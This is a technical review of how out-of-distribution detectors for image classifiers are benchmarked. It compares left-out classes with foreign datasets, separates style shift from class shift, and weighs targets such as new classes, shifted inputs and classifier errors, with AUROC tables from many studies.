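A tester can get new classes from another dataset instead of removing classes from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, tested their CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN. House numbers are new to these networks, but so are the tight cropping, colours and backgrounds of the Street View pictures. A detector could separate the two datasets by style alone, and might do just as well if the SVHN pictures showed a class the networks already knew, such as cats. Left-out classes come from the same source as the known ones, so a detector has much less to use apart from the class.

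### A score that depends only on style

Suppose a detector can use two features of an image. The class feature averages 0 for known classes and 1 for new ones. The style feature averages 0 for the training source and 4 for another source. The two features vary independently, and each is normally distributed around its average with a variance of 1. If the averages of two groups differ by $d$ in one feature, the AUROC for separating the groups by that feature is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

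| Score | Left-out classes | Other dataset, new classes | Other source, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class feature | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Style feature | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sum of both | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The style feature performs best by a clear margin on the other dataset but is useless on left-out classes. The sum also does very well on the other dataset, but it does worse than the class feature alone on left-out classes because the style feature only adds noise there.

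Even when all the classes come from one source, a left-out class can differ from the rest in style, including its typical backgrounds, colours and object sizes. If a tester leaves ships out of CIFAR-10, most of the water disappears from the training data too, and a detector might flag ships because of the water around them. Leaving out dogs changes the backgrounds much less, because cats appear in many of the same places.

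A separately published dataset can come close to a left-out-class test. Tian and colleagues compared histograms of pixel values and found that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were very similar, but SVHN was very different. They suggest that the two CIFAR datasets may be similar because of how they were made. Testing a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 is therefore much like testing it on left-out classes.

Images from the two tests also differ from known images at different depths in a network. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* trained an 18-layer residual network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation after each of its four blocks of layers. Images of the other six classes produced activations much like those of known test images in the early blocks and different ones only in later blocks. SVHN images differed strongly in the early blocks, which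 respond to edges and textures, but less in later ones.

### Grading each change separately

Researchers often divide foreign data into near-OOD, which resembles the training data in content and style, and far-OOD, which does not. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN is far. Tian and colleagues object that these terms only describe how difficult detection is, along a single scale. They instead describe each dataset by two changes, covariate shift and semantic shift (which they call concept shift), and test CIFAR-10 networks on three kinds of data:

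- CIFAR-10-C changes the style by increasing amounts and keeps the classes.
- Ten splits of CIFAR-100 bring new classes at increasing distances from the known ones, in a similar style.
- SVHN changes both.

To make the splits, they represented each class name by 300 numbers that reflect how the word is used in a large collection of text. They compared each CIFAR-100 name with all ten CIFAR-10 names and sorted the CIFAR-100 classes by their highest similarity into ten groups of ten. The closest group includes buses and pickup trucks, and the furthest includes sunflowers and telephones. But classes with similar names do not always look alike. Orchids are in the second-closest group and streetcars in the third-furthest, although a streetcar looks more like a truck than an orchid looks like anything in CIFAR-10.

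Tian and colleagues also derived two scores, one for each kind of shift. In a typical classifier, the last layer multiplies a feature vector $f$ by a weight vector $w_k$ for each class. The logit is therefore $z_k = \lVert f\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\varphi_k$, where $\varphi_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. With $M$ classes, the gap between the largest logit and the average logit splits into two factors:

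$$D = \max_k z_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_k z_k = \underbrace{\lVert f\rVert}_{\text{length}} \times \underbrace{\Bigl(\max_k \lVert w_k\rVert\cos\varphi_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \lVert w_k\rVert\cos\varphi_k\Bigr)}_{\text{angle score}}$$

The gap $D$ limits how far the prediction can be from giving every class the same probability. If $\text{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction, then $D - \ln M \le \text{KL} \le D$. For the earlier photograph with logits of 4, 3 and eight zeros, the average logit is 0.7, so $D = 4 - 0.7 = 3.3$. Its divergence is 1.41, between the limits of 1.0 and 3.3. If the feature vector were half as long with the same direction, every logit would halve. Confidence would fall exactly as it does with a temperature of 2, but the angle score would stay the same.

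Tian and colleagues expect corrupted images to activate the network more weakly, which shortens the feature vector. They expect the feature vectors of images from new classes to point less clearly towards any one class, which lowers the angle score. They tested both scores on a standard 28-layer residual network and on a version trained with their method, Geometric ODIN, which adds two learned numbers per image. Because these numbers help make training predictions confident, length and angle can respond more to the image itself.

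| Network | Score | AUROC, weakest to strongest motion blur | AUROC, closest to furthest new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Length | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Standard | Angle | 0.61 to 0.81 | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Geometric ODIN | Length | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| Geometric ODIN | Angle | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.88 to 0.95 |

Detection gets easier as either change grows, so the tests work as graded scales, though somewhat uneven ones. The scores are less good at separating the two changes. In the standard network, the angle score detects both blur and new classes better than the length score does. With Geometric ODIN, the length score is better at detecting blur, as intended, but the angle score still does better under light shot noise (grainy corruption), at 0.69 against 0.65. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the two shifts are hard to isolate in images, because noise often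 makes the class ambiguous too.

### When the ranking of scores reverses

The choice of test data can decide which score looks better. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, Tian and colleagues report these averages over five training runs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, similar style | SVHN, different style |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.667 | 0.936 |
| Length (Geometric ODIN) | 0.607 | 0.932 |
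| Angle (Geometric ODIN) | 0.797 | 0.887 |
| Length × angle (Geometric ODIN) | 0.714 | 0.958 |

Mahalanobis distance scores 0.16 AUROC higher than plain confidence on SVHN and 0.14 lower on CIFAR-10. Both differences are far larger than the variation between training runs. The combined score, length times angle, has the best result on SVHN but scores 0.09 lower than plain confidence on CIFAR-10. Plain confidence does slightly worse on SVHN, supposedly the far dataset, than on CIFAR-10, the near one.

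This pattern is weak in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance leads by 5.5 points on SVHN and trails by 1.7 on CIFAR-100, though the 1.7-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Tian and colleagues draw no clear conclusion from the test that trains on CIFAR-100 and uses CIFAR-10 as foreign data. They note that earlier papers had left out this combination or reported only small improvements on it. If researchers tend to leave out tests where their methods gain little, published comparisons will favour scores that respond to style.

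Style may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the classes also differ in how closely they resemble those in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10's trucks resemble CIFAR-100's pickup trucks and buses, but nothing in CIFAR-100 resembles a house number.

### The same methods on both tests

Achanta and Tagasovska (2021) ran both kinds of test with one network design in *Uncertainty Surrogates for Deep Learning*. Their method assigns each class a fixed black-and-white pattern, such as a picture of a digit, and trains the network's second-to-last layer to reproduce the pattern of the correct class. The uncertainty score is the distance between this layer's output and the pattern of the predicted class.

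In their first experiment, Achanta and Tagasovska trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, or the reverse, and did the same with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing. In the second, they trained on five random classes from each of these four datasets and used the other five as new classes. They describe the second experiment as "much more challenging" because the known and new images are more alike. Their score had the highest AUROC for all four datasets in the second experiment, but for only two of the four training sets in the first. Having fewer training classes may also make the second experiment harder, because a network can separate them without learning some features that could help reveal a new class.

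*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compares more methods, including Generalized ODIN, which changes the last layer of the network to improve detection, and Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give all classes equal probability on a large collection of unrelated images. The six other datasets are SVHN, a collection of textures and four sets of scenes. All results are for 18-layer residual networks.

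| Method | Six other datasets, mean AUROC | Left-out CIFAR-10 classes | Left-out TinyImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.944 | 0.925 | 0.813 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.972 | 0.902 | 0.761 |
| Outlier Exposure, with confidence as the score | 0.986 | 0.963 | 0.787 |

Generalized ODIN improves on plain confidence by almost 4 points on the other datasets but does worse than plain confidence on both sets of left-out classes. Outlier Exposure is nearly perfect on the other datasets and helps with the left-out classes from CIFAR-10, but not with those from TinyImageNet.

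These results also show similarities between the two tests. With plain confidence, left-out CIFAR-10 classes are about as hard to detect as some of the other datasets, whose individual AUROCs range from 0.908 to 0.955. Training methods that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on the other.

Outlier Exposure's success seems to depend on which unrelated images are used in training. On the small datasets, the nearest neighbours of the foreign test images were often among these training images, so the test images were not entirely unfamiliar. Such neighbours were harder to find on larger tests with ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft. The average AUROC on these larger tests was 0.827 with ordinary training and lower with Outlier Exposure, at 0.789 or 0.715 depending on which collection supplied the unrelated images.

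### New classes from the same source as ImageNet

A matched test for ImageNet networks needs new classes whose images come from the same source. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took theirs from ImageNet-21k, which was collected in the same way as the usual 1,000-class version. Its classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and many overlap with the known ones. The selection had four steps:

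1. Remove the known classes and everything above or below them in the hierarchy. "Frozen dessert" is above "ice cream", for instance, so its pictures may show ice cream.
2. Remove all living things, because their part of the hierarchy has gaps. "Herbivore" is not above "cattle" in WordNet, yet it contains pictures of cattle.
3. Remove classes that a more general version of the learned rule might cover. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as a familiar class that merely looks different.
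4. Compare the remaining classes by eye and remove those that look too much like known ones. For example, people can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless they see the two side by side.

The first two steps left 5,074 candidates, and checking each against every known class would have taken more than five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared only classes with the same direct parent in the hierarchy, which left 13,831 pairs. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Many of the known classes are animals, but the dataset contains no animals or plants, so it cannot test confusions like the one between viceroy and monarch butterflies.

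Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows five of them, including the newer ViM and ASH-B, which use the representation before the last layer. The first column uses OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from another source. The last column measures whether photographs of new classes score as more foreign than images from ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other depictions of known classes.

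| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |

ViM and ASH-B beat plain confidence by 4.3 and 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but neither beats it on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight alternatives improves on plain confidence by as much as 1 point. Among the images on which the scores disagreed most, Yang and colleagues found that ViM tended to flag those that look like textures and ASH-B those that look like text. Such images appeared to be more common in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD.

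Every AUROC in the last column is below 0.5, so a drawing of a known class usually scores as more foreign than a photograph of a new class. Plain confidence is close to chance, and the other scores do worse. This supports the paper's conclusion that many newer detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

The drawings might be less similar overall to the training images than the photographs of new classes are. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet image, using a network trained without labels on a separate collection. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance. At similar distances, free energy, ViM and a third newer score, ReAct, still detected ImageNet-R more easily than ImageNet-OOD. For plain confidence, the difference was not statistically significant. The check depends on how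 well the distance measures similarity, but it makes a difference in overall similarity a less likely explanation.

A further experiment used five untrained 50-layer residual networks with random weights. No image should have been more foreign than another to these networks, so every AUROC should have been about 0.5. The detectors nevertheless rated blurred images as more foreign than clean ones and noisy images as less foreign. The AUROC for ImageNet-OOD stayed close to 0.5. The scores therefore depend on some image statistics even in an untrained network, and ImageNet-OOD seems to provide few such cues.

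### Semantic and covariate shift on separate axes

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* builds a larger benchmark around the same distinction. It treats each image as having some attributes that determine its class and others that can vary without changing the class. The ImageNet part tests semantic shift with the Easy and Hard classes of Vaze and colleagues, and covariate shift with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. A second part leaves out some bird species as new classes and uses a separate dataset, Waterbirds, which places known species against different backgrounds.

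The largest logit is one of the scores that the paper recommends. For a standard 50-layer residual network, however, almost all of its improvement over plain confidence comes from covariate shift:

| Test | Plain confidence | Largest logit | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.646 | 0.679 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.805 | 0.867 | 6.2 |
| New classes, Easy | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.1 |
| New classes, Hard | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.0 |

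An overall average would hide this, because the AUROC over the whole benchmark, including the birds, rises from 0.781 to 0.793, which looks like a modest improvement in detecting any kind of shift. The numbers are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues, although the new classes are different.

### When the "unknown" images contain known classes

Even a test set with the right source is misleading if its images show classes the network knows. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as known if it showed any object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

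| Test set | Source of the images | Share containing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | other collection | 59.5% |
| Species | other collection | 57.0% |
| Easy classes of Vaze and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | 53.4% |
| Hard classes of Vaze and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | 41.6% |
| New classes of Galil and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | 38.2% |
| Textures | other collection | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k | 20.2% |
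| OpenImage-O | other collection | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | other collection | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from the choice of classes. Places includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases the class is new but the picture also contains something known, as when a photo of a table knife includes a plate. Left-out classes can have both problems, even though they share a source with the training data. The selection by Galil and colleagues still includes orange trees, although "orange" is a known class.

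Contamination limits the score that a good detector can reach. An ideal detector would recognise every known object and perfectly separate the new images. On the Easy classes, the 53.4% of images that contain known objects would score like ordinary ImageNet images, so the detector's AUROC would be 0.534 × 0.5 + 0.466 × 1, or 0.73. Plain confidence got 0.80 on these classes in the benchmark above. It can exceed the ideal detector's score only by giving low confidence to many images that contain a known object, which the test counts as successes.

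Test images that contain known objects can penalise better networks. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a Vision Transformer recognised oranges in the background of a picture of a flying fox, and its confidence counted as an error. A 50-layer residual network wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as correct. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images that contained known objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four test sets, Mahalanobis distance improved more than plain confidence on all four.

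They also built a new test set, NINCO, and checked each of its 5,879 images themselves to exclude known objects. Of its 64 classes, 35 come from Species and only one from ImageNet-21k, so its images can still differ from ImageNet in style. ImageNet-OOD tries to control both the objects and the style.

Newer scores compare better with plain confidence on NINCO than on ImageNet-OOD. With a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Mahalanobis distance and ViM clearly beat plain confidence. Style may explain part of the difference between the datasets, but the network may too, since Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks trained on the 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to pretraining. They found that it did not help substantially more with classes that also appear in ImageNet-21k than with other classes.

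A detector can be sensitive to style and do well on photographs, yet still accept images that people would find obviously unlike its training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested 17 kinds of simple artificial input, such as completely black, white or grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. Mahalanobis distance and ViM, when used with ConvNeXt, accepted all the black, white and grey images as known, while plain confidence rejected them all.

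### Detectors based on CLIP

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal for detectors based on a large CLIP model. The baseline, maximum concept matching (MCM), compares an image with the names of the known classes and applies softmax to the similarities. NegLabel adds 10,000 words unlike those names and flags images that match the added words better than the class names.

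| Method | iNaturalist plants | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.966 | 0.897 |
| NegLabel, 10,000 words | 0.994 | 0.827 |
| NegLabel, 40,000 words | 0.986 | 0.884 |
| ClusterMine | 0.990 | 0.915 |

NegLabel almost solves the plant test but does 7 points worse than the baseline on ImageNet-OOD. The cause is uncertain because one test contains only plants and the other contains none. The extra words may happen to describe plants well but cover too few of the objects in ImageNet-OOD. Consistent with this explanation, using 40,000 words removes most of the gap.

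Adaloglou and colleagues' ClusterMine beats the baseline on both tests, so newer detectors can improve on one without doing worse on the other. It groups the training images by appearance, finds a name for each group in a large list of words and treats the remaining words as foreign. However, the list comes from WordNet, which also supplied the class names of ImageNet-OOD, so the foreign words probably include the names of many test classes. The detector would not have this advantage with a newly invented product.

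All four methods in the table do worse on ImageNet-OOD than on the plants. Scores on ImageNet-OOD are higher than in the 2023 experiments, which may be because of CLIP's much broader training as well as better detection methods.

### When class and style change together

A reasonable objection is that deployed systems often encounter both shifts at once. A new disease may first appear at a hospital with different scanners, and a car may encounter an unfamiliar vehicle on a foggy night. Tian and colleagues write that the two shifts "almost always" occur together in images. From this point of view, another dataset is a more realistic test than left-out classes.

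Another dataset tests only one combination of class and style. In the example with two features, the style feature had an AUROC of 0.998 because the style differed by 4 units. If the style of a new class differed by only 0.5 units, that AUROC would be 0.64. The class feature would have an AUROC of 0.76 in both cases. A good result on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect a new disease in images from the usual scanner, or a new product on an assembly line with a fixed camera.

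Deployed systems also receive images of known classes in new styles, which most other-dataset tests do not include. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. Among ordinary ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly, plain confidence then rejected 18% and ViM rejected 22%. Among correctly classified images from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in styles such as drawings, plain confidence rejected 42% and ViM rejected 69%. ViM would therefore discard many more useful predictions than plain confidence if users began to submit drawings, although it scores better on OpenImage-O.

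The objection is strongest when the tester knows which source the new classes will come from. If a hospital is about to replace its scanners, images from the new scanners are the right test data, and testing on left-out classes from the old scanners could make a detector look worse than it would be in use. But a high AUROC on new diseases from the new scanners could still be due entirely to the change of scanner. To separate the effect of the scanner from that of the disease, the tester would also need images of known diseases from the new scanners and of new diseases from the old ones.

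## Which inputs should a good score flag?

When a hospital replaces its scanners, a detector that flags the first images from the new machines is reacting to a real change. If the classifier still diagnoses those images correctly, however, the flags only cost the doctors time. Researchers disagree about whether such flags are successes or false alarms, and their tests use three different targets:

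- Inputs from new classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should accept a known class in an unfamiliar style, because machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data.
- Inputs from any other distribution. A blurred photograph of a cat then counts as foreign even if the classifier recognises the cat. The researchers behind Generalized ODIN, one of the methods in the previous section, took this approach.
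- Inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, and Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, defend this target.

### One detector, three results

Suppose a tester has 100 photographs. Forty are ordinary, and the classifier gets 38 of them right. Thirty are blurred but show known classes, and it gets 18 of them right. The other 30 show new classes, so it gets them all wrong.

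| Photographs | Number | New classes | Any other distribution | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, right | 38 | accept | accept | accept |
| Ordinary, wrong | 2 | accept | accept | flag |
| Blurred, right | 18 | accept | flag | accept |
| Blurred, wrong | 12 | accept | flag | flag |
| New class | 30 | flag | flag | flag |
| Total to flag | | 30 | 60 | 44 |

Precision is the share of flagged photographs that belong to the target, and recall is the share of the target that the detector flags. The next table gives precision and then recall for three detectors.

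| What the detector flags | New classes | Any other distribution | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 from new classes | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.50 | 1 / 0.68 |
| All 60 blurred or new | 0.50 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.70 / 0.95 |
| The 44 errors | 0.68 / 1 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 1 / 1 |

Each detector is perfect for one target, but they leave the user with different predictions. The detector that flags only new classes accepts 70 photographs, and the classifier is wrong about 14 of them. The detector that flags everything blurred or new accepts only two errors, but it also rejects 18 correct predictions.

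### Accepting known classes in a new style

Yang, Zhou and Liu call their approach full-spectrum detection. They divide test data into ordinary images, shifted images of known classes, and near and far images of new classes. A good score should put both groups of known images above both groups of new ones. They built three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Training data | Shifted, known classes | New classes, near | New classes, far |
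|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | MNIST | SVHN, USPS | letters, clothing | textures, objects, scenes |
| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | digits, clothing, textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
| COVID | chest X-rays from one source | chest X-rays from two other sources | bone X-rays, CT scans | digits, objects, textures |

On DIGITS, a detector based on free energy accepted images from all four groups. Yang, Zhou and Liu propose a score that tries to remove the effect of style. It is the logarithm of

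$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the estimated probability of the network's final features and $p(x_n)$ that of simple statistics from its first layer, which mostly reflect style. If blur makes both 100 times smaller, the ratio stays the same. If a new class appears in a familiar style, only $p(x)$ falls. The method assumes that content and style vary independently, which is doubtful for classes with typical backgrounds, such as ships.

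It can be hard to say what counts as a new class. The COVID benchmark treats its CT scans as foreign, although they come from COVID patients and so show a disease the classifier knows. One could equally call them a known class in a very different style. All 375 shifted X-rays in the benchmark are positive cases, compared with about half of the training images, so the test changes the class frequencies as well as the source.

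*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a later version of the OpenOOD benchmark, includes full-spectrum tests. For example, a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports results for many scores on a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. In the table, "Hard" means the Hard classes of Vaze and colleagues, and the averages cover these and four other sets of new classes. ASH-S is related to ASH-B but also rescales the features.

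| Score | Average, standard test | Average, full-spectrum | Hard, standard test | Hard, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.816 | 0.677 | 0.721 | 0.567 |
| Free energy | 0.840 | 0.667 | 0.721 | 0.529 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.826 | 0.663 | 0.626 | 0.438 |
| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.547 |

Every score performs much worse when the known images include shifted ones. ASH-S is still the best on average, largely because it detects textures and plants well, but it does slightly worse than plain confidence on the Hard classes. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, 15 of the 23 scores had an AUROC below 0.5 for the Hard classes, and the best reached only 0.591.

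A full-spectrum AUROC also depends on how many shifted images the tester adds. If a score has an AUROC of 0.90 for separating ordinary photographs from new ones and 0.50 for separating blurred photographs from new ones, its combined AUROC would be 0.73 with the 40 ordinary and 30 blurred photographs in the example. The same score would have a combined AUROC of 0.70 if there were equal numbers of ordinary and blurred photographs.

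The main objection to a class-based target is that it ignores errors on known classes. In the example, a perfect detector of new classes accepts all 12 misclassified blurred photographs, including any that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. DIGITS is a more extreme case, because a small network trained only on MNIST will probably misclassify many street numbers, yet a detector gets a perfect score for accepting all of them.

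### Known and new classes under the same corruption

In most full-spectrum tests, images of known classes change style but images of new classes do not. On a real road, though, fog would obscure both familiar and unfamiliar vehicles. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the 15 standard corruptions at the highest severity to both groups. Under a distribution-based target, a detector would have to flag every image in this test, so the comparison only makes sense if the goal is to separate the classes or find the errors.

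The ImageNet classifier was a large convolutional network, and the CIFAR-100 classifier was a smaller residual network trained with augmentation that makes it more robust to corruption. Each result is an average over five sets of new images. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradient from comparing the network's prediction with a uniform one.

| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
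|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.869 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.616 |
| Largest logit | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.771 | 0.642 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.759 | 0.378 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 | 0.756 | 0.629 |
| GradNorm | 0.573 | 0.774 | 0.436 | 0.507 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.777 |

When test images are corrupted, most existing scores fall towards chance on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, ViM and the nearest-neighbour distance fall well below chance, so they usually rate a corrupted image of a known class as more foreign than a corrupted image of a new class. Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest that statistics collected from clean training images no longer match the test images. That would explain why these scores stop separating known classes from new ones, but not why they rank them the wrong way round. GradNorm improves under corruption, so it would be unwise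 to read too much into any single score's result.

Plain confidence degrades less than the distances do, and part of its degradation may not be a fault. Severe corruption causes many errors on known classes, where low confidence is appropriate but a class-based AUROC still penalises it.

DART, the method that Lee, Yang and colleagues propose, uses the test images themselves and no training data:

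1. In the first batch, divide the images into two groups by confidence, and average the features of each group. One average represents known classes and the other new ones.
2. In each later batch, compare every image's distances to the two averages, and use the result to assign it to a group.
3. Leave out images far from both averages, then move each average part of the way towards its group in the new batch.
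4. At regular intervals, use confidence to check whether the two averages have changed places, and swap them if they have.

DART does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because noise and blur damage different layers.

This makes the task easier than classifying one image at a time. In the main tests, half of each batch came from new classes, all from a single dataset. DART's AUROC was 0.681 when all five new datasets were mixed, using clean images and a 50-layer residual network. DART can reportedly work when only 1% of images are new, provided that the averages are stable early on.

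The results also depend on where the new classes come from. Of the five sets used with ImageNet, only ImageNet-O comes from the larger ImageNet collection. Under corruption, DART's AUROC was between 0.930 and 0.994 on the other four sets but 0.666 on ImageNet-O, where plain confidence reached 0.622. ImageNet-O is unusually hard because of how its images were selected, but the gap also suggests that adding the same noise to two datasets does not remove the differences that come from their sources.

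### Flagging every shifted input

One argument for flagging shifted images of known classes is that some are unfit for the task. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make a prediction invalid. It argues that a detector should reject images with such artefacts, but notes that there is no generally accepted boundary between the two. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also calls for detectors of covariate shift, but it defines this shift by comparing how often attributes such as lighting occur in training and testing, so the definition applies to a collection of images rather than to any single image.

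When a shift is small, a user can notice that the source has changed even if the score barely separates single images. Gabetni and colleagues used standard detectors to separate ordinary ImageNet images from shifted ones. On ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the original, most detectors had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.59. On larger shifts, ViM and two distance-based scores reached 0.85 to 0.87. If the scores of two groups are normally distributed with equal variance and the AUROC for single images is 0.56, comparing the average scores of 100 independent images from each group would raise it to 0.93. That would justify inspecting the camera, but it would not show which photographs to reject.

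Jaeger and colleagues object that what counts as an outlier is highly subjective under covariate shift. If a training set includes some slightly blurred photographs, there is no obvious point at which a blurrier photograph falls outside the training distribution. Even with an agreed boundary, a detector meant to flag everything outside that distribution would flag images that the classifier handles well, such as the 18 in the example.

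### The conflict between detecting a shift and coping with it

A robust classifier produces nearly the same output for a clear photograph and a blurred copy. Suppose the output is exactly the same, so that $f(b(x)) = f(x)$ for every photograph $x$ and its blurred copy $b(x)$. Blur then does not affect the classifier's predictions, but any score computed from the output of $f$ has the same distribution on the clear and blurred photographs, so its AUROC for detecting blur is 0.5.

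Averly and Chao found this pattern with two 50-layer residual networks, one trained on ImageNet in the usual way and the other as part of CLIP. They set each threshold so that plain confidence accepted 95% of ordinary images, then measured how many shifted images it accepted. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings of ImageNet classes.

| Shifted images | Standard network: accuracy | Standard network: accepted | CLIP: accuracy | CLIP: accepted |
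|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

On the three sets with larger shifts, CLIP is more accurate, but its confidence is less useful for rejecting the shifted images. A larger CLIP model classified 87.7% of ImageNet-R correctly and accepted 96.1% of it, compared with 95% of ordinary images. Under a distribution-based target, this model would look like the worst detector of the three on ImageNet-R, although it makes by far the fewest errors there.

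Training a network to notice foreign images can also make it worse at classifying shifted ones. Li and colleagues compared two 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with Outlier Exposure. The second network minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[\ell(f(x'), u)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $u$ gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The second term, which Outlier Exposure adds to ordinary training, covers the unrelated images, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts.

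Outlier Exposure improved the detection of new classes on most test sets, though not on MNIST. On images of known classes with covariate shift, it lowered accuracy by over 10%. The loss has no term that separates blurred cats from outliers, so the network may learn to treat both the same way. Lower confidence would not reduce accuracy by itself, but when the network gives all ten classes almost equal probability, small disturbances can change which class is most probable.

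The experiment used one design, one training dataset and one collection of outliers, so the size of the accuracy loss may not carry over to other cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell too, so some of the damage is not specific to shifted images. Still, Outlier Exposure would look like an improvement on a benchmark that measures only the detection of new classes, because the drop in accuracy would not show. Methods that do not change the classifier's training seem to avoid this drop. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed about the same when Guglielmo and Masana applied several scores that edit a trained network's activations.

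Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose deliberately between detecting a shift and generalising to it. They point out that network designs and data augmentation are meant to make predictions insensitive to harmless changes, so using the same predictions to detect those changes conflicts with that aim. The conflict is weaker if a separate detector, working from the image or from early layers, flags changes such as blur while the classifier ignores them.

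### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao argue that making the classifier's errors the target resolves the dispute over shifted images. The score should then flag a blurred photograph only if the classifier mislabels it, so the same photograph may pass with a strong classifier and be flagged with a weak one. The other two targets are special cases. Flagging only new classes is right if the classifier never makes a mistake on known ones, and flagging everything shifted is right if it labels every ordinary image correctly and every shifted one incorrectly.

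Jaeger and colleagues also conclude that a score should flag the inputs a classifier gets wrong, and they argue from the stated purpose of the research. Papers on detection often begin by saying that classifiers fail silently and users need a warning, but then test whether a score can tell two datasets apart. The usual test even rewards a score for accepting ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) finds that most measures still treat errors on known classes separately from detection of new classes.

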